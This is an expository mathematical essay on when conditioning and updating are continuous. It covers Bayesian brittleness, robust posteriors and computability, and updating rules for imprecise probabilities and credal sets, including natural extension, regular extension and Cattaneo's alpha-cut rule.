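Let Pₙ put half its probability at −1/*n* and half at 1, and let *P* put half at 0 and half at 1. Moving half the probability a distance of 1/*n* turns one into the other, so the Wasserstein-1 distance between them is 1/(2*n*). Now condition on the outcome lying between 0 and 1 inclusive. This excludes −1/*n*, so Pₙ now puts all its probability at 1, while *P* is unchanged. The posteriors are 0.5 apart for every *n*, both in Wasserstein-1 distance and in total variation. The event has probability 1/2 under Pₙ and 1 under *P*, so the discontinuity in Wasserstein-1 distance does not come from dividing by a probability near zero. The example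 shows no discontinuity in total variation, because the priors were already 0.5 apart.

Conditioning on an event can be discontinuous at *P* when *P* puts positive probability on the event's boundary, because a tiny shift can move that probability into or out of the event. If *P* gives the boundary probability zero and the event positive probability, conditioning on the event is continuous at *P* under weak convergence. For a credal set on a closed interval of outcomes, conditioning is continuous if every member meets both conditions.

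Alternatively, the analyst can replace the sharp event with a smooth likelihood. Real instruments do not separate 0 from −0.001 perfectly. Suppose an instrument reports "inside" with a probability that rises linearly from 0 at −0.05 to 1 at 0.05. That probability is 0.5 when the outcome is 0 and 0.49 when it is −0.001. After an "inside" report, the lower point has probability 1/3 under *P* and 0.329 under Pₙ with *n* = 1,000. The priors were 0.0005 apart in Wasserstein-1 distance and the posteriors are about 0.005 apart, so updating magnifies the distance about tenfold instead of causing a jump.

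Sprungk proves that a bounded, continuous likelihood is enough for the posteriors to converge whenever the priors do. A rate requires more: the outcomes must lie within some distance *D* of one another, and the likelihood must have a finite Lipschitz constant Lip(*L*). Wang and Gorodetsky's constant for Wasserstein-1 distance is then

$$\frac{2D\,\mathrm{Lip}(L)+\sup L}{E_P(L)}.$$

For the instrument above, with outcomes between −0.1 and 1, this is about 31. With an instrument a hundred times sharper, it would be about 2,900.

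### Bayesian brittleness

The bound also helps to explain a result that alarmed some users of Bayesian statistics. In *On the Brittleness of Bayesian Inference*, Owhadi, Scovel and Sullivan (2015) studied how a posterior changes when the statistical model is slightly wrong. A model assigns a distribution of the data to each value of a parameter. They keep the prior over the parameter fixed and let each of these distributions change to another within a small distance α. They measure α either in total variation or in the Prokhorov metric, which corresponds to weak convergence and so counts moving probability a short distance as a small change, as well as changing probabilities slightly.

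Their theorem requires that the model does not concentrate probability on single points. As a region of data values shrinks, its largest probability under any parameter value must go to zero. Most models of continuous data meet this condition. Then for every α, however small, if the data are measured precisely enough, the perturbed models' posterior expectations of the quantity of interest cover at least the whole range of values possible under the original prior. This holds for any data and any number of data points. Two statisticians with nearly identical models can therefore reach opposite conclusions from the same data.

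Owhadi and colleagues illustrate the mechanism with a quantity between 0 and 1 whose mean is unknown. Under model *a*, the data concentrate near 0 when the parameter θ is near 0 and near 1 when θ is near 1. The prior for θ is uniform. A single measurement gives 1/2, and by symmetry the posterior estimate of the mean is also 1/2. Model *b* is the same, except that for every θ below 0.999 the density is a billion times lower inside a narrow gap around 1/2. If the measurement is precise enough to fall entirely within the gap, it is far more probable under model *b* when θ is above 0.999 than when θ is below. The posterior estimate of the mean is then close to 1. A similar gap for large θ instead would bring the estimate close to 0.

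Averaged over θ, model *a* has a density of about 0.42 at 1/2. A gap of width *w* therefore changes the joint distribution of parameter and data by about 0.42*w* in total variation. A measurement that fits inside the gap has a probability of at most about 0.42*w* under model *a*, and far less under model *b*. The ratio in the bound is therefore at least about 1, so the bound excludes nothing. Narrowing the gap makes the models more alike, but it also makes a measurement that fits inside the gap less probable at the same rate.

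With finitely many possible data sets, greater precision cannot make the probability of the observed one shrink to zero. Owhadi and colleagues give the example of a bag of 102 coins, one of which always lands heads while the rest are fair. Somebody draws a coin, tosses it ten times and gets ten heads. The probability that it is the unfair coin is about 0.91. If the supposedly fair coins actually land heads 49 per cent of the time, the correct probability is about 0.93, so the error is small. Under the original model, ten heads had a probability of about 0.011, which gives a constant of about 93. This constant is large but fixed, so a sufficiently small error in the model must have a small effect.

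A second theorem concerns priors that an analyst specifies through finitely many features, such as the distribution of the first *k* moments (the averages of *X*, *X*² and so on up to *X*ᵏ). Infinitely many other features remain free, and the posterior can again cover the full range. Owhadi and Scovel (2013), in *Brittleness of Bayesian Inference and New Selberg Formulas*, put numbers on this for the mean of an unknown distribution on the interval from 0 to 1. The prior estimate is 1/2 and the analyst observes one data point to within δ. The highest posterior estimate is then at least

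$$1-4e\left(\frac{2k\delta}{e}\right)^{1/(2k+1)}.$$

For the formula to guarantee a value of 0.9, δ must be about one millionth when *k* = 1, about 4 × 10⁻¹¹ when *k* = 2 and about 10⁻²³ when *k* = 5. Brittleness might set in at coarser resolutions, but with several moments fixed, the formula doesn't guarantee it at the resolution of any real instrument.

### Are the perturbed models a fair test?

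One objection is that model *b* has its gap exactly where the data point fell, and no statistician would choose such a model in advance except by extraordinary coincidence. Owhadi and colleagues reply that a sensitivity analysis always looks for the worst prior after the data are in, so the objection would rule out all of robust Bayesian analysis. This is a fair point about worst-case bounds, but it does not show that the worst case is likely. They accept that one could instead ask how often two posteriors would differ if the data were random.

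They argue that instability persists after this change too. Suppose one prior excludes every distribution within some distance of the true one, and a second prior mixes the first with a probability of 0.001 on distributions close to the truth. The two priors differ by at most 0.001 in total variation, but as data accumulate, the second prior's posterior converges to the truth while the first's stays away from it. Constructing this pair doesn't require knowing the data in advance.

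Another objection is that the worst models make the actual data so improbable that a sensible analyst would exclude them. Owhadi and colleagues test this by requiring every distribution in the model to give the data a probability within a factor α of a reference value. In their example, which estimates the probability that *X* is at least 3/4, the highest prior estimate is 1/2 and the highest posterior estimate, in the limit of precise data, is 1/(1 + 1/α²).

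| Allowed factor α | Highest posterior estimate |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.8 |
| 10 | 0.99 |

At α = 1 the answer is perfectly stable, but only because every distribution gives the data the same probability, so the data provide no evidence for one distribution over another. A tolerance that applies to each data point separately compounds. At 10 per cent per point, the highest estimate is 0.87 after ten points and more than 0.999 after fifty. Owhadi and colleagues conclude that there is a trade-off between learning and robustness, and suggest that coarse models may be safer than elaborate ones when information is limited.

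### Ways to restore stability

Sprungk attributes the brittleness under perturbed models to the choice of distance. Owhadi and colleagues compare models by averaging over all the data that might have been observed, so a large change confined to a tiny region of possible data counts as small. A stricter distance compares the likelihoods at each possible data value, averages the difference over the prior, and takes the largest result. Under this distance, a narrow gap counts as a large change. The difference between models *a* and *b* at the value 1/2 is about 0.42 however narrow the gap. The posterior is stable under the stricter distance because the precision of the measurement affects the error and the evidence equally and cancels from their ratio. However, the analyst must know the likelihood accurately at the observed data, which agreement between the model and the overall distribution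 of the data does not guarantee.

The same difficulty arises when perturbations are measured by the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which averages the logarithm of the ratio between two densities. Owhadi and colleagues accept that controlling this divergence gives a form of robustness when the data are random, but point out that numerical approximations to a posterior would then also have to converge in this divergence, not just in total variation.

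Miller and Dunson (2015), in *Robust Bayesian Inference via Coarsening*, change the observation instead. They assume that the recorded data are a slightly corrupted version of ideal data that do follow the model. The analyst therefore conditions on the ideal data being close to the recorded data, rather than equal to them. To define "close", the analyst chooses a distance between the two samples' overall distributions and a tolerance. If the model can come within the tolerance of the data, the probability of this event does not shrink to zero as the sample grows, so the denominator in the bound stays away from zero. Miller and Dunson prove that the posterior is continuous in the chosen distance.

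Miller and Dunson's example is a test of whether a coin is fair, with prior probability 1/2 on fairness and the rest spread evenly over all biases. The coin is fair, but recording errors make heads appear 51 per cent of the time. After 100,000 tosses with exactly that proportion of heads, the ordinary posterior probability of fairness is below one in a million. Their approximation raises the likelihood to the power 1/(1 + *n*/1250), where *n* is the number of tosses and 1,250 corresponds to an expected error of about 0.02 in the proportion of heads. This is equivalent to never counting more than 1,250 tosses. The probability of fairness is then about 0.96. If heads appear 56 per cent of the time, well outside the tolerance, it falls to about 0.004. The drawback is that the posterior never becomes fully concentrated, even when the data contain no errors.

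Engineers and geophysicists who use Bayesian methods often have a smooth likelihood already. In a *Bayesian inverse problem*, they infer an unknown cause *x* from noisy data *y* = *G*(*x*) + noise, where the forward map *G* usually comes from solving a physical equation. For example, *x* may be the conductivity of the ground and *y* a set of measurements from boreholes. A problem is *well-posed* in Jacques Hadamard's sense if it has a unique solution that depends continuously on the data. Without a prior, inverse problems are often not well-posed, because very different causes can produce almost the same data.

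In 2010 Andrew Stuart proved well-posedness for Gaussian priors and Gaussian noise, and later authors weakened the assumptions. Sprungk extended the results to errors in the prior and to Wasserstein distance. This matters when the unknown is a function, because two plausible Gaussian priors on functions are often at total variation distance 1 even when their parameters are almost equal. *Upper and lower bounds for local Lipschitz stability of Bayesian posteriors* (2025) covers errors in the forward map, which arise whenever a computer solves the physical equation approximately.

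These theorems are consistent with brittleness because they hold the noise level fixed, and their constants grow as the noise shrinks. With a uniform prior on the interval from 0 to 1 and one measurement near the middle with Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ, the total variation constant is about 0.4/σ, which is 4 for σ = 0.1 and 400 for σ = 0.001. An analyst with more precise data therefore needs to specify the prior correspondingly more precisely to get a guarantee that covers every possible error.

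### Conditioning by computer

Discontinuity also limits what algorithms can compute. A program that receives a distribution as a series of increasingly accurate approximations must commit to an answer after reading finitely many of them. In the boundary example, any finite number of approximations to a point at 0 is also consistent with a point at −1/*n* for some large enough *n*. A program that gave the right posterior for the point at 0 would therefore give the wrong one for that point at −1/*n*, however long it ran.

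In *On the Computability of Conditional Probability*, Ackerman, Freer and Roy (2010) prove that no algorithm can compute conditional distributions in general. They construct two random quantities that a computer can simulate to any accuracy, but whose conditional distribution encodes the halting problem, the question of whether an arbitrary program ever stops, which no algorithm can solve. Conditioning remains discontinuous even when restricted to joint distributions whose conditional distributions vary continuously with the observed value. The difficulty disappears when there are finitely many outcomes, or when independent noise with a bounded, computable density blurs the measurement.

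## Conditioning when some distributions rule the observation out

A credal set can contain some distributions that give the observation *B* probability zero and others that give it positive probability. Its lower probability for *B* is then zero and its upper probability is positive. Bayes' rule is undefined for the distributions that give *B* probability zero, so the agent needs a further rule to update the set.

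*Natural extension* returns the vacuous set on the outcomes in *B* whenever the lower probability of *B* is zero. *Regular extension* drops the distributions that give *B* probability zero and conditions the rest on *B*. It returns the vacuous set only if nothing remains, that is, if the upper probability of *B* is also zero. When the lower probability is positive, both rules condition every distribution in the set on *B*.

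Suppose a warning light is off, green or amber. When it is on, the two colours are equally likely, but the agent knows only that the probability that it is on is between 0 and 0.5. The light comes on. Under regular extension, green has probability 1/2, because every distribution that gives the light a positive probability of being on makes the two colours equally likely. Under natural extension, the probability of green can be anything from 0 to 1, because one distribution in the original set gives the light probability 0 of being on. If the original range had been 0.001 to 0.5, both rules would have given 1/2.

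The usual argument for regular extension, given in *Credal Networks under Epistemic Irrelevance* (2017), is that a distribution must be at least partly wrong if it gave probability zero to something that then happened. Walley's theory does not settle which update to use. Its central requirement is *coherence*, which means that the agent's prices for bets before and after an observation must be consistent with each other. According to *Conservative Inference Rule for Uncertain Reasoning under Incompleteness* (2014), conditioning is the only coherent update when the lower probability of *B* is positive, but there can be infinitely many coherent updates when it is zero. *Updating beliefs with incomplete observations* describes natural extension as the most cautious of these, and regular extension as the most cautious that also meets one extra condition.

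Neither rule is continuous. With finitely many outcomes, both are discontinuous at exactly those credal sets where the lower probability of *B* is zero, the upper probability of *B* is positive, and regular extension gives an informative result.

Regular extension jumps because such a set has a member that gives *B* probability zero. Moving a tiny probability *r* in that member to one outcome in *B* produces a distribution that makes the outcome certain after conditioning on *B*. Adding one such distribution for each outcome in *B*, together with the averages that convexity requires, changes the set by at most *r* in total variation but makes its update vacuous.

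The result of natural extension jumps when the set shrinks. Mixing every member with a small share *r* of one member that gives *B* positive probability produces a new set that lies inside the old one and within *r* of it. The new set's lower probability for *B* is positive, so the result changes from vacuous to informative however small *r* is. Natural extension is therefore upper semicontinuous, whereas the result of regular extension can suddenly shrink at a limit, as it did for Halpern's coin.

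### Cattaneo's first example in full

Cattaneo's first example, in which *X* equals 1, 2 or 3 and the agent learns that *X* is not 2, contains both jumps. The agent's only assessment is that *X* has lower expectation *x*. Since *X* − 2 is zero when *X* is 2, ruling out that outcome leaves the total expectation of *X* − 2 unchanged and only divides it by the probability of the observation:

$$E_P(X\mid B)=2+\frac{E_P(X)-2}{P(B)}.$$

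If *x* is above 2, the numerator is positive for every member of the set. Dividing it by a probability can't decrease it, so the worst case is P(*B*) = 1, and the updated lower expectation is *x*. If *x* is below 2, some members have a negative numerator, and dividing by a small P(*B*) magnifies it. At *x* = 1.99, the shortfall of 0.01 grows to 1 when P(*B*) is 0.01, which lowers the expectation to 1, the lowest value *X* can have. The same happens for *x* below 2 but arbitrarily close to it, because the set always contains a distribution for which P(*B*) equals the shortfall.

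| Original lower expectation | Lower probability of *B* | Updated by natural extension | Updated by regular extension |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.99 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| 2.01 | 0.01 | 2.01 | 2.01 |

Before the observation, a maximin agent offered a sure 1.5 in exchange for *X* keeps *X* in all three cases. Afterwards, the agent still keeps *X* in the 2.01 case but exchanges it in the 1.99 case, and the same is true for any other sure payment between 1 and 2. In the case of exactly 2, the choice depends on which extension the agent uses.

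### Learning from reports that may be wrong

Statisticians meet the same problem when they try to start from ignorance. Someone who starts with a vacuous credal set over coin tosses never learns from the tosses, because the set includes distributions that give opposite predictions after the same data. Bradley, in *Coherence, Learning and Invariance*, gives an example of a distribution in which heads and tails are equally likely on the first toss, but the second toss almost always differs from the first. After a head, this distribution makes another head very improbable, while other members of the set make it nearly certain.

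Walley's alternative was *near-ignorance*, a set that is vacuous about the next outcome but not about everything. The best-known example is his *imprecise Dirichlet model*. For yes-or-no trials, it assumes that each trial succeeds independently with an unknown chance θ. The credal set contains every beta distribution for θ with a fixed strength *s* and a mean *t* anywhere between 0 and 1. Roughly, *s* is a number of imaginary earlier trials and *t* the share of them that succeeded. After *k* successes in *n* trials, the probability that the next trial succeeds is

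$$\frac{k+st}{n+s}.$$

With *s* = 1, this ranges from 0 to 1 before any data and from 0.7 to 0.8 after 7 successes in 9 trials. The model therefore appears to combine initial ignorance with learning.

Piatti, Zaffalon and colleagues (2009) showed in *Limits of Learning about a Categorical Latent Variable under Prior Near-Ignorance* that the agent learns nothing about the next trial if it sees only a report of each trial and each report has a small known probability ε of being wrong. Cattaneo's second example uses this result. In it, 7 reported successes in 9 trials give a lower probability of 0.7 for success on the next trial if ε is zero, but a lower probability of 0 if ε is positive, however small.

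The cause is the priors with *t* close to 0, under which success is almost impossible. If reports are perfect, a single success rules out the hypothesis that trials never succeed, and the posterior then depends only on the part of the prior that allowed successes, however small. If reports can be wrong, errors might explain the whole record. With ε = 0.01 and no real successes, the probability that exactly seven of nine reports falsely show success is about 3.5 × 10⁻¹³. This probability is fixed, but *t* can be arbitrarily small. Once *t* is below about 2 × 10⁻¹², seven errors are a more probable explanation than seven successes. As *t* goes to 0, so does the posterior probability of success on the next trial.

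Piatti and colleagues prove this for any near-ignorance set, including Walley's. Suppose the prior set is vacuous about some continuous function *f* of the unknown chances. Then it contains priors increasingly concentrated where *f* is largest. If the likelihood of the data is continuous and positive there, conditioning leaves these priors concentrated there, so the upper expectation of *f* stays at the maximum of *f*. The same argument holds for the minimum. More data do not change this, because the likelihood remains positive.

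In Walley's model, when reports have finitely many possible values, the lower probability of an outcome rises above 0 if and only if some report could not have been produced by any other outcome. The upper probability falls below 1 if and only if some report could not have been produced by the outcome itself. For example, suppose a medical test never gives a false positive but sometimes misses the disease. One positive result raises the lower probability that the next patient is ill above 0. But no number of negative results brings the upper probability below 1, since each might be a miss. If the test can give both false positives and false negatives, the bounds stay at 0 and 1.

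It might seem that the agent could avoid the problem by predicting the next report instead of the next outcome. Piatti and colleagues consider three ways of doing this:

- The agent can take into account that errors keep the chance of a reported success between ε and 1 − ε. A near-ignorance set on that interval doesn't learn either.
- The agent can ignore this restriction, apply Walley's model to the reports and then correct for errors. This can produce impossible numbers. After nine reported successes in nine trials with ε = 0.1, the model gives a reported success a probability between 0.9 and 1, which the correction turns into 1 to 1.125 for a real one.
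- The agent can treat the reports as the truth. This is what most users of the model do, and Piatti and colleagues acknowledge that it has given useful results, even though its assumption is wrong in most real problems. They leave the discrepancy between theory and practice unexplained.

Natural extension has no jump at ε = 0 in this example, but only because it gives success a lower probability of 0 for every ε. With perfect reports, the probability of seven successes approaches 0 as *t* does, so the lower probability of the data is 0 and natural extension returns the vacuous set. An agent who used this rule would learn nothing even from perfect observations, which is why Walley's model uses regular extension.

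### Dropping the distributions that the data nearly refute

In both examples, the distributions responsible for the jump gave the observation almost no probability, while others in the set made it quite likely. Regular extension drops a distribution if it gave the observation probability zero, but keeps it in full if it gave a probability of 10⁻¹³. Cattaneo's *alpha-cut rule* instead drops every distribution that gives *B* less than a fraction α of the highest probability any member gives it. It then conditions those that remain:

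$$C_\alpha=\{P\in C:\ P(B)\ge\alpha\,\overline{P}(B)\},\qquad 0<\alpha<1.$$

Cattaneo justifies this by comparing it to updating by a Bayesian who holds a second-order probability distribution over the members of the set. This Bayesian would multiply each member's weight by the probability it gave to *B*, so members that the data nearly rule out would have almost no influence.

Cattaneo proves that the rule is continuous in total variation wherever the upper probability of *B* is positive. Every distribution left after the cut gives *B* at least α times that upper probability, so conditioning the reduced set is continuous. The rest of the proof shows that the cut itself is continuous.

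Let *C* and *C'* be credal sets at distance *r*, and let *u* be the upper probability of *B* in *C'*. A distribution *P* that survives the cut in *C* has a neighbour *P'* in *C'* within *r*. This neighbour may miss the threshold α*u*, but by no more than (1 + α)*r*, because P(*B*) and the upper probability each change by at most *r*. Now mix *P'* with a small share *w* of the member of *C'* that gives *B* probability *u*. That member exceeds the threshold by (1 − α)*u*, so the share

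$$w=\frac{(1+\alpha)r}{(1-\alpha)u+(1+\alpha)r}$$

is enough to make up the shortfall. The mixture belongs to *C'* because *C'* is convex, and it lies within *r* + *w* of *P*. As *r* goes to zero, so does *w*.

Convexity is essential here. If an agent stores two distributions, and one gives *B* a probability slightly below α times the other's, the cut removes it and the result can jump. In a convex set, averages of the two remain, including some close to the removed distribution.

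When the upper probability of *B* is 1 in both sets, as in the first example, the argument also shows that the rule magnifies distances by at most 2/(α(1 − α)), which is about 22 for α = 0.1 and about 202 for α = 0.01. This bound grows without limit as α approaches 0, where the rule becomes regular extension, and as α approaches 1.

In the first example, the cut prevents P(*B*) from falling below α, so the shortfall from 2 grows by a factor of at most 1/α. For *x* between 2 − α and 2, the updated lower expectation is

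$$2+\frac{x-2}{\alpha},$$

a line of slope 1/α that joins the two pieces of the old graph. With α = 0.1, an original lower expectation of 1.99 becomes 1.9, and the agent keeps *X* instead of taking the sure 1.5, as at 2.01. The choice now changes at *x* = 1.95. With α = 0.01, however, 1.99 still becomes 1 and the agent still makes the exchange. The rule is continuous for every α, but it protects this decision only if α is large compared with the error in the assessment.

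In the second example, even α = 0.01 removes the priors that caused the problem. The most favourable prior gives 7 successes in 9 a probability of about 0.085 when reports are perfect, so the threshold is about 0.00085. A prior under which the data require seven reporting errors gives them a probability far below that. *Continuous updating rules for imprecise probabilities* (Cattaneo, 2013) also reports a case with 7 successes in 10 trials and *s* = 2. The table gives the lower probability of success on the next trial.

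| Error rate ε | 7 of 9, regular extension | 7 of 9, alpha-cut | 7 of 10, regular extension | 7 of 10, alpha-cut |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.700 | 0.701 | 0.583 | 0.585 |
| 0.01 | 0 | 0.704 | 0 | 0.584 |
| 0.05 | 0 | 0.718 | 0 | 0.581 |
| 0.1 | 0 | 0.727 | 0 | 0.567 |

With the alpha-cut rule, an agent can learn even when it starts with no opinion about θ. Suppose the set contains every possible bias of a coin, and 70 of 100 tosses land heads. With α = 0.01, the probability of heads on the next toss lies between about 0.55 and 0.82. After 7,000 heads in 10,000 tosses, it lies between about 0.686 and 0.714. This agrees with Bradley's observation that the interval's width appears to shrink in proportion to 1/√*n*. Under regular extension, the interval would still run from 0 to 1.

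### What the repair costs

An agent who uses the alpha-cut rule can accept bets that together guarantee a loss. Bradley credits Cattaneo with an example that uses two lotteries of 100 tickets each. Lottery A is fair, but the agent knows nothing about the chances of the tickets in lottery B. Somebody tosses a fair coin, draws a ticket from A if it lands heads or from B if it lands tails, and announces only the ticket's number.

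Before the announcement, the agent is willing to pay 0.49 for a bet that returns 1 if the coin landed heads. Suppose the announced number is 17 and α = 0.1. The highest probability any distribution gave 17 is 0.505, reached when lottery B is certain to produce it, so the cut keeps the distributions that gave it at least 0.0505. Lottery A contributes only 0.005 to that probability, so heads now has a probability of at most 0.005/0.0505, or about 0.099, and the agent is willing to pay 0.90 for a bet that returns 1 if the coin landed tails. Together the two bets cost 1.39 and return 1 however the coin landed, so the agent is certain to lose 0.39.

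The agent would have made the same bets whichever number was announced. After each announcement, the agent keeps the distributions under which lottery B favours that ticket, but B cannot favour all 100 tickets. The loss disappears when α is at most 1/101, because then the cut removes nothing. Bradley suspects that a small enough α always prevents a sure loss when there are finitely many possible observations, but leaves the question open.

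The order of the data can also matter. Suppose a coin's probability of heads is either 0.9 or 0.3, the agent has no idea which, and α = 0.5. The coin lands heads once and tails once. The table gives the range of probabilities that the coin is biased towards heads.

| How the agent updates | Probability that the bias is 0.9 |
|---|---|
| On heads, then on tails | 0.125 to 0.417 |
| On tails, then on heads | 0 to 0.375 |
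| On both results at once | 0 to 0.75 |

When heads comes first, the agent discards distributions that strongly favoured the other coin, and a subsequent tails does not restore them. Under Cattaneo's remedy, the agent never discards a distribution permanently. It stores each one with its relative likelihood, multiplies the likelihoods as data arrive, and excludes distributions only when drawing a conclusion. The order of the data then makes no difference, and Cattaneo states that updating this richer model is also continuous. However, the agent must keep track of a function on the credal set as well as the set itself.

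Peden, Radzvilas and colleagues (2025), in *Ambiguity, Coherence and Performance*, raise further objections, one of which is that a single observation can eliminate a reasonable hypothesis. With α = 0.75 and a wide prior set, one toss that lands heads excludes the hypothesis that the coin is fair. A smaller α prevents this for coins but not in general. If ticket 17 wins a lottery with 1,000 tickets, that result had a probability of 0.001 if the lottery was fair and 1 if it was rigged for ticket 17, so even α = 0.01 excludes the hypothesis that the lottery was fair.

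Some of their other objections depend on how they apply the rule. They make a separate cut for each event on which the agent might bet, whereas Cattaneo makes one cut based on the data. In their version, an agent with α = 0.75 who has seen three heads and one tail assigns heads a lower probability of 0.736 and tails a lower probability of 0.721. The agent would pay 0.6 each for a bet on heads and a bet on tails, and so lose 0.2 for certain. Cattaneo's single cut gives one credal set for both bets, so this cannot happen. Similarly, they find that an agent who starts with a vacuous set and sees 200 heads in a row still has a lower probability of 0.75 for heads, the same as after the first toss. A single cut on all 200 tosses gives about 0.9986.

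They also simulated bets on coins of unknown bias and found no significant difference in profit between their alpha-cut agent and one who conditioned every distribution. A Bayesian with a single uniform prior did at least as well as both. These simulations used the separate cuts too, so they don't show how Cattaneo's version would perform.

### Keeping only the best distributions

At α = 1 the agent keeps only the distributions that gave the observation the highest probability. Gilboa and Schmeidler studied this *maximum-likelihood updating* in 1993. It coincides with *Dempster's rule*, the standard conditioning rule in a related theory of evidence, when the lower probability is 2-monotone and the credal set contains every distribution that respects its bounds on events. Augustin and Schollmeyer (2021), in *On Focusing, Soft and Strong Revision of Choquet Capacities*, warn that maximum-likelihood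 updating tends to overfit. For example, if the set contains every possible bias of a coin and the first toss lands heads, the agent keeps only the distribution under which the coin always lands heads.

Maximum-likelihood updating also has a jump, which occurs when two distributions nearly tie. Suppose an alarm sounds and the agent's credal set contains all mixtures of two accounts. Under one, only a gas leak can set off the alarm, and it does so with probability 0.301. Under the other, only a faulty sensor can, with probability 0.299. The rule makes the agent certain of a leak. If the two probabilities are swapped, the agent becomes certain of a faulty sensor. At an exact tie, the rule keeps both accounts, and the probability of a leak ranges from 0 to 1. The alpha-cut rule with α = 0.5 gives the full range from 0 to 1 in all three cases, which is less informative but stable.

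Grove and Halpern point out that maximum-likelihood updating can also depend on the order of the data, although Dempster's rule does not. The *geometric rule* is the opposite of maximum-likelihood updating. For these models, it keeps only the distributions that gave the observation the lowest probability. *Judicious Judgment Meets Unsettling Updating* (2017) shows that with this rule, as with ordinary conditioning, one cannot learn when starting from a vacuous prior, however strong the data are.

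### Excluding extreme distributions in advance

The agent could instead remove the troublesome distributions before seeing any data. Piatti and colleagues suggest excluding priors closer than some minimum distance to those that make an outcome certain, and report that learning was possible in preliminary experiments with such restrictions. In Walley's model, the agent might let *t* range from 0.001 to 0.999 instead of 0 to 1. With an error rate of 0.01 and 7 reported successes in 9 trials, the lower probability of success on the next trial would then be about 0.70, because seven real successes would be far more probable than seven errors under every remaining prior.

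This repair preserves coherence because the agent fixes the restriction in advance and then conditions as usual. In Cattaneo's first example, requiring P(*B*) to be at least 0.1 gives the same update whether the requirement is an original judgement or the result of a cut with α = 0.1. But an original judgement also affects the bets the agent accepts beforehand, so the agent's betting prices before and after the observation are coherent with each other.

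The minimum distance is hard to justify. Piatti and colleagues concede that it is arbitrary and that the restricted set no longer represents ignorance. Near-ignorance is attractive partly because it satisfies Walley's *embedding principle*, which holds that an event's probability should not depend on how finely the agent describes the alternatives. A minimum probability violates this principle. If every colour of marble must have a probability of at least 0.001, the lower probability of "not red" is 0.001 when the only other category is "other", and at least 0.01 when the agent lists ten other colours. The minimum must also be large enough to matter. In the example with seven reported successes, a lower limit of 10⁻¹³ on *t* would leave the agent almost as ignorant as before.

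### What defenders of coherence answer

A defender of coherence would say that the sudden change in the first example correctly reflects what the agent had accepted. Suppose an agent whose lower expectation for *X* is 1.99 is offered *X* for 1.8, with the deal void if *X* is 2. The agent rejects the deal beforehand, because one distribution in the set gives *X* = 1 a probability of 0.01 and *X* = 3 a probability of zero. With α = 0.1, the same agent accepts the deal after learning that *X* is not 2, since the updated lower expectation is 1.9. The agent's answer changes even though the observation only establishes that the deal is not void. Coherence forbids this. It requires the updated lower expectation to be 1 at *x* = 1.99 and 2.01 at *x* = 2.01, so every coherent rule has this jump.

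Augustin and Schollmeyer attribute the disagreement to different purposes of updating. In *focusing*, the agent applies unchanged general knowledge to the case at hand, so every distribution stays unless the observation is impossible under it. In *revision*, the observation is also evidence about which distributions are right. Ordinary conditioning of a credal set is focusing, and the alpha-cut rule is a mild form of revision. Focusing seems appropriate if the set describes a known population from which somebody has drawn one case. But if the set contains rival hypotheses about a single mechanism, as in the coin and reporting examples, it seems odd to ignore that the data were a trillion times more probable under one hypothesis than under another.

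Another answer is that the lower expectation leaves out information that would settle the most awkward case. *Desirability and the birth of incomplete preferences* (2015) describes beliefs by a set of *desirable gambles*, the ones the agent is disposed to accept. It notes that an agent can still learn from an event of probability zero. For example, someone who models height and weight with a joint normal distribution gives every exact height probability zero, but still has informative beliefs about weight given height.

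In Cattaneo's example, a lower expectation of exactly 2 means that the agent accepts *X* − 2 with any bonus, however small, but leaves open whether the agent accepts it without one. If the agent does, the updated lower expectation is 2, as under regular extension, because *X* − 2 pays nothing when *X* is 2 and the observation doesn't affect it. If the agent doesn't, and has made no other commitments, the updated lower expectation is 1, as under natural extension. A set of desirable gambles includes this information, so it determines the right update at 2, but the updates for lower expectations of 1.99 and 2.01 remain just as far apart.

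Bradley (2022), in *How to be an imprecise impermissivist*, argues that many coherent credal sets learn well. Walley's model is one of them, because its fixed *s* limits how slowly each prior can respond to data. But Piatti and colleagues show that this limit is not enough when observations can be wrong. A prior with *s* = 1 responds quickly to observed successes, but if its mean is close enough to zero, an agent using it will treat every reported success as an error. To learn from such reports and remain coherent, the agent must exclude those priors in advance, and so must start with some opinion about how often the trials succeed.

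## Combining two sets by intersection

An agent can also receive evidence as a second credal set from another informant. If the agent believes both informants, the right distribution must belong to both sets, so the agent keeps their intersection.

An agent who believes only that at least one informant is right should instead take the convex hull of the two sets, which contains every member of either set and all their averages. Unlike the intersection, the hull is guaranteed to move by at most *r* when each set moves by at most *r*, because any average of a member of one set and a member of the other is within *r* of the average, with the same weights, of their nearest neighbours in the moved sets.

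### Two reports about an alarm

An alarm sounds because of a gas leak, a faulty sensor or a power cut, with probabilities *p*₁, *p*₂ and *p*₃. An electrician rules out a power cut and has no other opinion, so the electrician's credal set *A* is the segment between certainty of a leak and certainty of a faulty sensor. An inspector has no opinion about how common leaks are, but believes that power cuts cause a fraction *h* of the alarms not caused by a leak, and that faulty sensors cause the rest. The inspector's credal set *B*ₕ is the segment from certainty of a leak to the distribution that gives a faulty sensor probability 1 − *h* and a power cut probability *h*.

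Suppose *h* is 0.001. One informant reports that power cuts never happen, and the other reports that they cause one in a thousand of the alarms without a leak. Both can be right only if alarms without a leak have probability 0. The intersection therefore contains a single distribution, which makes a leak certain, even though neither informant has an opinion about how likely a leak is. The same holds for every *h* above 0. At *h* = 0 the two sets are identical, and the intersection is the whole segment.

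A bet that pays 1 on a leak thus has lower expectation 1 for every positive *h* and 0 at *h* = 0. The inspector's sets for *h* and for 0 are *h* apart in total variation, but their intersections with *A* are 1 apart, the maximum. Under maximin, an agent choosing between the bet and a sure 0.5 would take the bet if *h* were one in a billion and the sure 0.5 if *h* were 0. Because there are only three outcomes, the jump would remain under any of the other usual distances.

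### Errors make the intersection too narrow

The intersection grows at *h* = 0, but an intersection can never suddenly shrink at a limit. Suppose, for contradiction, that sets *A*ₙ converge to *A* and sets *B*ₙ converge to *B*, and that each pair has a common member *P*ₙ at least ε away from every member of *A* ∩ *B*. With finitely many outcomes, the distributions form a compact set, so some subsequence of the *P*ₙ has a limit *P*. Each *P*ₙ belongs to *A*ₙ, and the *A*ₙ converge to the closed set *A*, so *P* belongs to *A*, and to *B* for the same reason. But then *P* is a member of *A* ∩ *B* that is at least ε away from every member of *A* ∩ *B*, which is impossible.

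Intersection is therefore upper semicontinuous. The same proof works for weak convergence on a compact infinite outcome space. It also shows that if *A* and *B* are disjoint, so are any two sets close enough to *A* and *B* respectively.

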